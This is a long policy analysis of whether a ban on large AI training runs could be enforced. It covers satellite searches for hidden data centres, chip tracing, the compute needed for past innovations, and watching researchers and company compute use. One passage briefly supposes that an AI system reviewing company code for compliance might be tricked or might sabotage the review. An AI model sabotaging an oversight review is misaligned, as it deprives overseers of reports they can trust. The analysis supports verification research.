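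Epoch AI, an independent research institute, has more practical experience of searching. It looks for large AI data centres in news reports, building permits and satellite pictures. Permits often include the address, and the pictures can show cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, its database in late 2025 covered 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or about 15 per cent of the roughly 15 million that manufacturers had delivered worldwide. Koopmanschap and Barten apply the 15 per cent to a later total of 20.2 million, but 2.5 million is only 12 per cent of that total.

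Epoch AI's database has grown a great deal since then and now covers 96 sites, whose computing equipment can draw 15.1 gigawatts. At about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, that is roughly 15 million H100-equivalents, although the world's total has grown too.

Even the smallest of these sites, at just under 50 megawatts, are well above the proposed detection limit. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI explains that some data centres are too obscure to appear in the news or in existing databases, and that many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of compute. Epoch AI therefore starts to have difficulty at about ten times the size that Koopmanschap and Barten suggest. The two findings are compatible because Clymer's program examined pictures of known data centres, whereas Epoch AI first has to work out where to look.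 Unlike a research institute, a government could scan its whole territory and demand records from builders and electricity companies.

Outside researchers can also measure sites in countries that would be hard to inspect. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the capacity of a Huawei data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7 per cent of that of Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Tennessee and the world's largest by computing power. That would be nearly 80,000 H100-equivalents. But Horinger is a commercial data centre, and a secret military one would probably leave fewer public traces.

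### Chips that nobody can place

Investigators could also use sales records to trace where each chip went. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to a particular company. Five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

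That left about 4.5 million chips. Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million of them to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixed group of other owners. Most of these owners are probably not hiding anything. Epoch AI thinks the most important are smaller cloud companies, and the rest include government-backed projects, firms that buy their own machines and national laboratories. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work could identify many of the owners and leave around a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster.

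In practice, nobody could hide a million chips in one place. Colossus 2 has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and draws nearly a gigawatt, as much as a medium-sized city. The missing chips would be a greater problem if their owners split them up. A million chips could fill 100 sites of 10,000 chips each, or 10,000 sites of 100.

The count is also less exact than it looks. Epoch AI compiles it from company earnings, analysts' estimates and press reports, and records who owns the chips but not where they are. The figure for China excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates separately. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out gaming cards and ordinary processors, which someone might be able to use to break a ban.

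The total is also already out of date. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity had grown by a factor of 2.6 in a year. In the third quarter, Broadcom shipped chips it makes with Google equivalent to about 2 million H100s. If the share of chips that investigators can't trace stayed the same, the number of untraced chips would grow as fast as the total, so a treaty signed later would start with more chips missing.

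Governments would have better records than Epoch AI does. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project's Plan A depends on finding nearly all existing chips, and the project expects the United States and China to trace the smaller holdings through the customer records of Nvidia, TSMC and other suppliers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests finding sites that the chip records miss by using the public statements and private documents of companies that sell other specialised equipment for data centres.

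### Sites that someone is trying to hide

A government could hide many of the signs that searchers use to find a data centre. It could generate its own electricity, so that no power company had a record of the load, or forbid power companies to share their records. It could put 10,000 chips inside a much larger factory, where cooling towers would look normal. Intercepting the site's communications would probably reveal little, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays on cables inside the building, and the operator could disconnect the machines from the internet.

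Moving the chips underground would hide them from cameras, but sensors might still detect the vibration of fans and compressors. Those sensors have to be close to the site, so they are more useful for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country. The operator could also install dampers to reduce the vibration.

A developer could also hide undeclared chips inside a declared data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends borrowing a practice from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors compare nuclear facilities with their design plans. Data centre inspectors could do the same and look for rooms missing from the plans.

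Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state is actively hiding its work, nobody can rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They think a site at the top of that range would be hard to conceal, but they say the whole question has not been studied enough.

The AI Futures Project instead estimated how many chips China could divert if it began a year before a deal and acted competently. The project's 80 per cent confidence range was 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute before the United States had unambiguous evidence of a violation, according to a reader who quotes the estimate in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*. Out of 20.2 million chips, that would be roughly 20,000 to 280,000. The project reports that its team had differing intuitions about secret projects and that it remains substantially uncertain. Both estimates are informed judgements,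 since no inspectorate has ever tried to find a data centre that a major power was hiding.

A state could also split its training run among sites too small for satellites to pick out, such as ten buildings with 1,000 chips each. So far, developers have split training between sites only for fairly small models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that progress in such training makes satellite searches and inspections less effective, but says that records of who has held each chip and reports from whistleblowers would still work.

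### What a site below the limit could train

In *Is a pause enforceable?*, a summary of their paper, Koopmanschap and Barten write that a pause seems enforceable as long as a training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. But a developer with fewer chips can do the same run by using them for longer. So whether the detection limit is good enough depends on how long a site of that size would take to break the ban.

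If each H100-equivalent performs 10^15 useful operations per second, 10,000 of them perform 10^19. They would reach 10^24 FLOP in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. The table applies the same calculation to other data centre sizes and to the other proposed limits. The judgements about visibility assume that nobody is hiding the site.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Can searchers recognise it from outside? | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
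|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Yes | 3 hours | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly | 28 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Rarely | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No | 4 months | 3 years | 320 years |

All these times would double if the developer trained with 16-bit numbers.

Physical searches are a real help in enforcing a ban on training runs above 10^27 FLOP, the limit that Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre propose. A site just small enough to escape notice would have to run for about three years to reach that limit, during which an employee might reveal it or an inspector might find it by chance. Such a long run is also a poor use of chips, because a developer who starts later can use better methods and cheaper hardware. Epoch AI estimates the longest worthwhile training time from trends in algorithms, hardware prices and budgets.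 A secret project under a working ban would find it hard to buy new chips, but it could still gain by waiting for better methods.

The main exception is a state that hides 100,000 H100-equivalents, which could reach 10^27 FLOP in four months. A ban at that level is therefore much harder for companies to evade than for a major power.

Proposals by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre would also limit the speed of a computing cluster, regardless of its use. Their limits, 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP per second, equal about 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, so satellites could help to enforce both. But both proposals would also require licences for much slower clusters, starting at about 100 H100-equivalents in one and 1,000 in the other. Satellites would be little help in finding unlicensed clusters that small.

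Physical searches would do almost nothing to help enforce a ban at 10^24 FLOP, as in the MIRI draft treaty. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could exceed that limit in 12 days, and a shipping container holding 100 could exceed it in four months. The limit of 10^25 FLOP that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose is only slightly easier to enforce, because 1,000 H100-equivalents would reach it in four months. Governments would have to rely on chip records and on people who knew about the site. The records would need to be nearly complete, because if a million chips were missing from them, those chips could be split into 10,000 groups of 100, each able to exceed 10^24 FLOP about three times a year.

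A site that broke the lower limits would still be far behind the leading developers. The largest training run that Epoch AI has estimated is the one for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need 19 months to match it, and one with 1,000 would need 16 years. The largest runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so if that trend has continued since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, some developers have probably passed 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI projects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027.

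Hidden sites could more easily repeat older work. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that the largest data centre of the time could train more than 20 models the size of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, in a month. A secret site one-twentieth as large could therefore have trained one every month.

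## Can small experiments be detected, and how much do they matter?

A developer with a few hidden chips could never train a leading model, but could use them to test a new training method within hours or days. Anyone with more chips could then use the method to get a better model from the same compute. Banning small experiments is worthwhile only if they lead to important improvements, and the ban works only if enforcers can find violators.

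### What past discoveries needed

Barnett collected 36 innovations used to pre-train two openly released models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he added up the operations needed to train every model in the paper that introduced it, and noted the speed of the hardware. If a government had capped research at the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model, about half of the innovations would still have been permitted. A cap on hardware at the speed of eight H100s would also have permitted about half.

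Scher puts the first of those caps at around 10^21 FLOP, which eight H100s can perform in a day and a half. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no computing. Most of them do the same arithmetic in a more efficient order, so a few training steps are enough to show that they work.

The table converts some of Barnett's figures into time on modern chips, at 10^15 useful operations per second for each H100.

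| Innovation | What it does | FLOP used | Time on one H100 | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2015) | Splits rare words into fragments | 9 × 10^18 | 2.5 hours | 19 minutes |
| AdamW (2017) | Adjusts the model's numbers during training | 1.8 × 10^19 | 5 hours | 37 minutes |
| Transformer (2017) | Basic design of most leading models | 4 × 10^19 | 11 hours | 1.4 hours |
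| FlashAttention (2022) | Moves less data around inside the chip | 6.2 × 10^20 | 7 days | 22 hours |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022) | Balance model size against training data | 1.05 × 10^23 | 3.3 years | 5 months |
| Multi-token prediction (2024) | Trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 3.85 × 10^23 | 12 years | 18 months |

The newer entries used much more compute, and the same is true of the full list. Of the 22 innovations from before 2023, 15 used less than 10^21 FLOP. Of the 14 since then, only three did, and all three were methods for spreading training over many chips. Barnett finds that the compute used to develop a new innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. If that continued, the median innovation of 2028 would take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. A site of that size draws about a megawatt and would still rarely be recognised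 in satellite images.

Researchers may have used more compute than they needed because they had it. Barnett expects that under a cap they would run smaller experiments and abandon unpromising ones sooner, so his figures don't show the least compute each discovery required.

His figures also leave out failed experiments. Noam Shazeer of Google, one of the transformer's inventors, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that even a brilliant idea in machine learning has about a 2 per cent chance of working. Taken literally, that means about 50 attempts for each success. Fifty projects the size of the transformer paper would take 2 × 10^21 FLOP, or three days on a server with eight H100s. Fifty projects the size of the Chinchilla paper would take the same server more than 20 years. Counting failures therefore makes little difference for the discoveries that needed the least compute, but it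 puts those that needed the most far out of a small group's reach.

Two other gaps are harder to fill. Barnett could not include the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and those methods may need more compute. He also left out post-training methods, which may have taken less compute to find, although companies have since been using more compute for post-training.

### Ideas that pay off only at scale

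A small experiment can show that a method works on a small model without showing how well it will work on a large one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined an estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern features from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same score. Together, the improvements they tested, including the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10. Adding published estimates for features they had not tested brought the total to less than a factor of 100.

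Most of the missing gain seems to come from innovations that help more as training runs get bigger. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to a typical large training budget in 2023 gives a 352-fold gap, but that is a long extrapolation, since the biggest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters.

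In the group's other example, small experiments gave the wrong answer. In 2020, OpenAI researchers estimated how best to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more training data. They recommended too little data, partly because their test models were small, and the Chinchilla experiments corrected the error two years later. On a logarithmic scale, this correction and the transformer together account for 88 per cent of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

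Gundlach and colleagues infer that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow the discovery of better algorithms. Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow it dramatically. The two disagree less than it seems, because Barnett measures how much compute it took to introduce an idea, while Gundlach and colleagues measure how much the idea improved results. The transformer took little compute to introduce and was already well ahead of the LSTM in small tests, so a small group could have seen that it was better, but not by how much. Without a large cluster, though, the group would have gained little from it. Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that some methods may do worse in small tests but better at scale, and a small group would probably discard these.

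Large companies try to get round this by testing in stages. Jeff Dean, also of Google, told Patel that researchers there try ideas on small models, test the promising ones on medium-sized models, and then include those that still work in large experiments. He thought it would be very helpful to screen 100,000 ideas at a thousandth of full size. But a thousandth of the Grok 4 training run would be 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which would take eight H100s about two years. A test that is small for Google may therefore be far too big for a group in hiding.

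Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, takes the opposite view. He told Patel in November 2025 that researchers need some compute to prove an idea, but not necessarily the most anyone has. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that helped start the current boom, used two chips, and no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64. Sutskever's company has less money for compute than its largest rivals, so he has an interest in this being true. Patel objected that the transformer became standard only after people had tested it with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed.

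Small experiments may be more useful for improving data. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes training models with public methods and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 FLOP per model, which takes one H100 under three hours, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12 and better methods by a factor of 3.7. These models were too small to show gains that appear only at scale, and careful data selection may matter less for large models. Still, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that better data may account for most of what people call algorithmic progress.

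### Research by AI agents

AI systems now carry out many such experiments. Anthropic reported that AI completed 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 per cent in March (cited in Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*).

A single server is enough for some of this research. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, left an AI agent running for two days to improve the training of a small language model. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together made a somewhat larger model train 11 per cent faster, according to *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026). Some critics replied that companies had automated similar searches for years.

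*Karpathy's Autoresearch* (Bansal, 2026) reports that Karpathy's code can train a GPT-2-class model in about two hours on eight H100s, which is at most 6 × 10^19 FLOP. A cap set at the compute OpenAI used for GPT-2 would now allow more than a dozen such models.

Other automated projects are of similar size. In *RSI-Master* (2026), agents had 12 hours and one H100 to improve a pre-trained model with four billion parameters, so at least some post-training research fits on one chip. *Discovered, Not Designed* (2026) reports thousands of chip-hours for a complete automated search for better ways to pre-train language models, and hundreds for a search for better reinforcement-learning algorithms. A server with eight chips supplies about 1,000 chip-hours in five days.

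Agents can also carry a mistake from a small model to a larger one. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that tuned a small image-recognition model and then moved to one about four times as large. Two techniques that had hurt the small model helped the larger one, but the agent rechecked its earlier choices only after a person told it to. The larger model also had to distinguish 100 kinds of image instead of 10, so size may not explain the whole reversal.

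If AI agents can supply almost unlimited ideas and labour, compute for testing those ideas may become the main limit on research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how well extra research labour can replace compute, using two models that give opposite results. Labour replaces compute easily in the first model, but achieves little without more compute in the second, which assumes that experiments must grow along with the largest training runs.

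Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on how much small experiments matter as mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about the largest models, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs and may learn to do so better. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's researchers each ran a record number of experiments in August 2026. But they had been getting more help from agents and more compute, so it is unclear how much each contributed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that AI companies often spend a large part of their compute on experiments, which suggests that the companies, at least, find this use of compute worthwhile.

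How much a ban on small experiments would add depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. If they do, a ban on large training runs would already hold back much of the research, and policing small experiments would add little. If they don't, AI agents running on a few hidden chips could keep finding better methods for as long as the ban on large runs lasted.

### Why a small experiment leaves no usable trace

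A server with eight H100s draws about 8 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car, so it has none of the outward signs of a data centre. Scher knew of no reliable way to find every cluster of this size, but did not examine the question in detail.

Finding small experiments would take even more complete chip records than finding hidden data centres, since an experiment on eight chips uses only one in every 2.5 million of the 20.2 million chips that Epoch AI had counted. Searchers would also have to look beyond famous laboratories, because Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. Some experiments don't need a data-centre chip at all. The machine used for the transformer paper had a peak speed of about 85 trillion operations per second, close to that of one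 high-end gaming card today.

The experiments are also short. Eight H100s could repeat all the training in the transformer paper in an hour and a half, so an inspector who arrived the next day would find an idle server. By then the researcher would know whether the idea worked and could write the result on a sheet of paper.

Even an inspector who arrived in time would need to understand the program. It can be short (Karpathy's agent worked on only 630 lines of code), and a forbidden experiment can look much like ordinary machine learning code. *Discovered, Not Designed* used the same search method to improve language models and to predict how long people will watch a video. A government might ban the first use but would have little reason to ban the second, even though both involve training many small models and keeping the best.

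With so little physical evidence, Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective means of finding covert research.

### What inspectors can see on declared chips

Experiments are easier to notice on chips that inspectors already monitor, including those that researchers rent from cloud companies. Software could sort jobs on these chips by readings such as power draw, and cloud companies already offer similar tools to spot unauthorised cryptocurrency mining. If a treaty banned all new training, the software would only have to tell training from inference. Scher points out that most realistic bans would be narrower. The software would then have to tell forbidden training from permitted training, and the two can produce the same readings.

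Inspectors would learn more by reading the code. Scher suggests reviewing training jobs on monitored clusters for methods that had not been published before the ban. A covert group might find a better algorithm using a few chips of its own, but to get the full benefit it would want a large cluster, where an inspector could notice the unfamiliar method. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the most valuable innovations help mainly at scale, this check would remove much of the reward for secret research. It would not help against a state with a large hidden cluster.

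To catch the experiments themselves, the review would also need to cover small jobs. The MIRI draft treaty starts monitoring training at 10^22 FLOP, and two-thirds of the innovations Barnett studied used less than that in total.

AI agents need a capable model to write their code, so inspectors could also look for requests to such models. The agents in *RSI-Master* could send requests to outside models at up to two million tokens a minute. If those models run on declared chips, their operators could screen the requests for banned research, as many already do for other prohibited uses. But users could disguise their requests, and a group with its own copy of a capable model could run it on hidden chips.

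Scher also suggests making chips that run only models on an approved list. The nearest precedent is software meant to stop people from copying films and music, which has a poor record.

### Limiting size or limiting purpose

To enforce a limit on the size of experiments, inspectors would have to measure very small amounts of computing. Barnett gives the example of a monthly allowance of 10^21 FLOP. One H100 can perform that many operations in less than 12 days, so a government would need a meter on every H100 in the country. Barnett's other example, a limit of five H100s per owner, would require only a register of chips, but it would let each owner use about 13 times that allowance every month.

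A limit of 10^21 FLOP per project, combined with a limit of eight H100s per owner, would still have allowed about a third of Barnett's 36 innovations. Neither limit would have stopped the transformer. To do that, a hardware limit would have to be below a tenth of an H100, so it would cover gaming computers in people's homes.

Even a loose limit on cluster size would affect universities. The university cluster that Clymer's satellite program missed draws half a megawatt, enough for about 500 H100s, or a hundred times the five-chip limit. Seven of Barnett's 36 innovations came from universities, and six of those used less than 10^21 FLOP. A size limit would therefore restrict much academic computing while still allowing most of the AI advances that universities have contributed. A government could license large university clusters for other kinds of science, but someone would then have to check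 how researchers used them.

A rule that judged research by its purpose would have been hard to apply to Barnett's list. Byte-pair encoding and the transformer came from work on machine translation, which a reviewer at the time could reasonably have approved as a useful application. Warp specialisation, which DeepSeek later used to divide work inside a chip, dates from 2014, before large language models existed. A reviewer today would be quicker to suspect a new version of the transformer, but might approve a better filter for web pages, even though better data may matter more than better algorithms.

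Researchers who wanted to evade the rule could present a general training method as medical research, and might test it on X-rays first. Reviewers could ignore the stated purpose and judge the likely effect. But the effect of some methods becomes clear only in large training runs, which the government would also have banned.

A purpose rule would be easier to apply if it covered only companies that have built advanced models. Companies produced 29 of Barnett's 36 innovations, and inspectors know where the major companies are. The companies' true share may be lower, because developers tend to cite their own work, as DeepSeek did for five of the 17 innovations listed for its model. The narrower rule would spare hobbyists and most universities, but it would also miss anyone who quit a company and continued the work on a rented server.

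## Can researchers and companies be watched instead of their experiments?

An experiment on eight chips may leave nothing for an inspector to find, but someone has to think of it, run it and use the result. Governments could watch the people most likely to do such work, and the companies that employ many of them.

### What the draft agreement restricts

The MIRI draft treaty has two articles on research. Article VIII restricts only research that would materially advance the development of superintelligence (AI much more capable than people at all mental tasks) or make the treaty harder to verify. The restrictions cover more efficient chips for the second reason, since a hidden data centre that used them would draw less power and be harder to find.

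Scher and colleagues would also allow restrictions on quite different approaches to AI, such as copying the structure of the brain, if these began to look promising. The draft is less clear about methods for getting better results from a finished model. Its definition of development methods excludes those that don't change the model, such as better prompts, but the commentary says the ban should cover advances in the algorithms used for inference.

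A research division within a new international technical body would settle such questions. Every member country would have a representative in the division, and researchers could ask it whether a project was allowed. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could extend the restrictions immediately, but the extension would lapse after 30 days unless an executive council approved it. The council would at first consist only of the United States and China, each with a veto. Other governments, such as those of France and India, could therefore help interpret the rules for their laboratories but could not block those rules.

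A legal project could become a crime within a week, so the authorities would have to keep researchers informed. Article IX gives this job to a national agency in each country, which would also punish violations and run a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries. A hospital researcher who happened to find a much cheaper way to train models could report it there without telling anyone else.

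The United States and China would reassure each other by interviewing people who used to do restricted research, tracking where they work, and placing auditors in organisations whose permitted work resembles what the treaty bans. Scher and colleagues also point to the International Science and Technology Center, which governments set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. A research ban would put many AI specialists out of work, and finding them other jobs would reduce the temptation to join a secret project.

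### How many people would inspectors have to watch?

Whether researchers and companies can be watched instead of their experiments depends on how much skill a person needs before the authorities monitor them. Scher and colleagues collected rough numbers for several groups.

| Group | Approximate number | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to building the leading models | Hundreds | Common belief in the industry; the head of Amazon's advanced AI laboratory put it below 150 |
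| Technical staff at leading AI companies | 5,000 | 2,708 contributors named in reports on six models, plus an allowance for other companies |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 | Estimated attendance |
| Employees of the main chip companies | 1 million | Company headcounts |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions | Users of AI software sites and online courses |

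An agency would need about 350 interviewers, each working 200 days a year, to interview each of the 70,000 conference attendees for one day annually. It would need 50,000 to do the same for 10 million people with basic knowledge. Watching researchers is therefore practical only if the authorities can safely ignore nearly everyone who merely knows how to train a model.

Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure. That suits a ban aimed at the leading companies better than a general ban on small experiments. Some of the discoveries in Barnett's 2025 dataset came from universities or work on translation, where an agency might not have thought to look.

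Most of these people would probably obey the law. For this reason, Scher makes the speculative guess that a criminal ban would cut the effort put into frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. Scher cites work on deterrence and expects investors to withdraw too, but gives no calculation and says the figure depends on how credible enforcement is. A cut of that size among the 5,000 technical staff would leave the equivalent of 50 to 500 people at work. The upper end is more than the 150 or so people whom the head of Amazon's laboratory would trust to build a leading model.

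Those who remained would usually be scattered and short of chips, but a government project could gather willing researchers in one place and promise them protection from the law. The guess is therefore more useful for predicting what companies would do than for judging the danger from a hostile state.

### Finding a secret project

Scher lists 28 ways to enforce restrictions on research. Eight are for finding or deterring secret projects, twelve for monitoring organisations that have declared themselves, five for checking what declared chips do, and three for stopping dangerous models, methods and data from spreading. The twelve monitoring methods require an organisation that inspectors know about and can enter, so they apply mainly to companies. Inspectors would depend much more on the first eight against a secret state project or an independent researcher.

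Scher ranks whistleblowers first in that group. The model is a programme at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator. The programme gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties the SEC collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The SEC can fund its rewards from fines, but a foreign government's secret laboratory would not pay any, so treaty members would have to fund the rewards themselves.

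The draft treaty relies more on protecting informants than on paying them. Scher and colleagues concede that cash rewards might look like paying citizens to betray their countries. The treaty would cancel any confidentiality agreement that stopped someone from reporting a violation, and offer asylum to informants and their families. The asylum offer has precedents in US law. A 1949 law let the CIA bring in up to a hundred defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law provided up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union.

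A company that broke the ban would be especially exposed to whistleblowers, because many employees would know and some would already have doubts about the work. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. A state could choose staff for loyalty and make it dangerous for them or their relatives to talk, but a large project would still involve many people. An independent researcher might have no colleagues, in which case the most likely informant would be someone outside the project, such as the person who sold or rented out the chips.

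Interviews reach people who would never come forward. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. Under the draft treaty, an official from the researcher's country could sit in to prevent mistreatment. That would protect employees of ordinary companies, but a scientist from a secret state laboratory would be unlikely to confess in front of a government official. Polygraph tests would help little. The CIA and the National Security Agency require them for all staff, but scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. Scher would still use a weak result, but only as a reason to investigate further.

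An interview or a tip could lead to a search. Researchers usually write down their ideas and results, so a search may turn up notes and code even if the chips are idle. The draft treaty would require a country to open a suspected site within 24 hours. Inspectors could watch the site in the meantime and search anyone who left. That might stop somebody from carrying off a server, but 24 hours is long enough to erase a disk.

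The executive council must also approve each of these inspections by consensus, so the United States or China could block a search of its own territory. The draft allows only 20 inspections a year in any one country, while the world may have thousands of data centres of around one megawatt. Inspectors could therefore confirm a good lead from a whistleblower or an intelligence agency, but they would find very little by searching at random.

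Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country has no right to refuse a short-notice inspection, but no member has ever demanded one, so there is no record of what would happen if a powerful state refused. Governments may have judged that an accusation would do too much diplomatic damage, or the threat of inspection may have deterred some violations. Independent researchers are easier to deal with because their own governments would usually be glad to help. Local police could get a search warrant, or run a sting in which an officer pretends to rent chips for forbidden work.

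### Watching known companies

Auditors could work permanently inside the few companies that are best placed to break a ban. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used resident inspectors since 1978 and keeps two at each commercial nuclear power plant. These inspectors can learn a good deal by reading instruments and walking around the site. An auditor at an AI company would instead have to follow the work of hundreds of people who write code all day, often with AI agents writing more.

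Scher therefore suggests having an AI system read all the code, experiment logs and research documents, and report only what bears on compliance. It could report to the auditor that a program contained a new training method without revealing the program. Companies already use similar tools to look for bugs. To rely on such a system for a treaty, inspectors would need proof that every relevant file was checked, and confidence that nobody could trick the system and that it wasn't trying to sabotage the review.

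A company's managers could create an innocent-looking set of files for the reviewer and keep the real work elsewhere. Scher proposes several ways to make this harder. Monitoring software would run on employees' computers, and people in the most sensitive jobs would work in secure rooms without their own devices. At least five employees from different departments would regularly sign a statement that they knew of no forbidden research. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 similarly requires chief executives to certify their companies' financial reports and punishes false statements. Signatures cost little to collect and would worry the staff of a law-abiding company, but Scher thinks they would be useless against a highly competent adversary.

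Researchers could also register their plans before starting. This would mainly prevent accidental violations, but it would also make it harder for violators to claim they had made an honest mistake. If an unapproved experiment were discovered, either the reviewers had misjudged the plan or somebody had avoided registering it. Reviewers would still have to predict what a project might lead to, which is as difficult here as under any other rule based on purpose. Scher adds a review of results before publication, which raises separate legal questions.

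The draft treaty would instead limit permitted training runs above 10^22 FLOP to a list of approved methods kept by the technical body. A developer would submit its code and data in advance, and an American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. They could stop a run because its method was not on the list, without having to judge whether the method was dangerous.

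Like any review of training on declared clusters, this check could deny all three kinds of violator much of the benefit of a secret discovery, unless a state had enough hidden chips to train elsewhere. It works much better for code than for data. Scher notes that improvements in training data may be hard to detect and that methods for proving which data went into a model need more research. A developer could therefore run an approved program on secretly improved data.

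### When AI systems do the research

All the checks on people become less useful as AI systems take over their work. A secret project with 300 researchers has 300 possible informants, and an intelligence agency might notice their new jobs, travel and sudden silence. If ten people and many AI agents can do the same work, there are far fewer people to interview and hardly any recruitment to detect. Scher says that most AI research now needs both experts and compute, but will need only compute once AI systems are good enough.

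The shift of research work from people to AI models is already well under way at companies such as Anthropic. The estimate of tens of thousands of relevant researchers will become less useful each year, because someone without their skills could use a capable model instead. Prison sentences don't deter copies of a model, so Scher's guess about criminalisation has the same problem.

One response would be to stop companies from building models that can do AI research. Scher's example is a rule that limits computer code to 5 per cent of a model's training data and requires a low score on tests of research ability. No test can yet establish the limits of a model's abilities, so a low score would not prove that the model was safe. The rule would also come too late for the models that companies already use for AI research.

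Governments could instead try to prevent others from getting those models. A secret project would then need both hidden chips and a stolen or openly released model. But Scher doubts that companies could protect their models from a well-resourced state, and a company's own government might be able to get the model without stealing it.

Automation does help inspectors in one respect, because reading everything an AI agent writes raises fewer legal and moral objections than reading an employee's messages, and a company can record each job the agent starts. Inspectors at a known company could use those records to track how compute is used, and focus less on which person or AI thought of an experiment.

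### Counting a company's research compute

Compute accounting would show how a company divides its chips between research, customers and other uses. Dean and Larsen, whose proposal the AI Futures Project published in November 2026, would have the company keep a database of every job on its chips. For a research job, the entry would record who started it, which chips it ran on and for how long, and what code and data it used. It would also link to any AI agent that launched the job and to any jobs that followed from it. One made-up entry lists 96,000 chip-hours for a training program, along with the collection of web pages it used.

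For each customer conversation, the company would record the account, the model, the amount of text and whether it later used the conversation for training. It would keep a transcript unless it had promised the customer not to. The company would then convert hours on different chips into a common unit, estimate how many chips were idle, and sort the rest of the work into categories using AI and human reviewers.

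The company might publish the totals every two weeks, along with an estimate of the error and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that it said did not improve AI capabilities. It would pick these projects at random, with those that used more compute more likely to be picked. An independent auditor would check the report.

Once outsiders could trust the totals, a government could limit the share that went to research on AI capabilities. Dean and Larsen illustrate this with an imaginary company before and after a cut.

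| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research on capabilities, including customer conversations used for training | 66% | 20% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The company could still choose its experiments. An inspector would not have to decide whether an idea was too dangerous to test, because all the company's work on capabilities would draw on the same compute allowance. If the company tried a thousand small ideas, it would have less compute left for its next large model.

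Such a limit would also cover work that a ban on large training runs misses. Epoch AI found that final training runs accounted for a small part of research compute spending at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest included experiments, which the European Commission leaves out when it counts the compute behind a model. Lifland also argues that if a government only delayed large runs, better methods would pile up unused and could produce a sudden jump in capability when the runs resumed. A rival might also steal the methods in the meantime.

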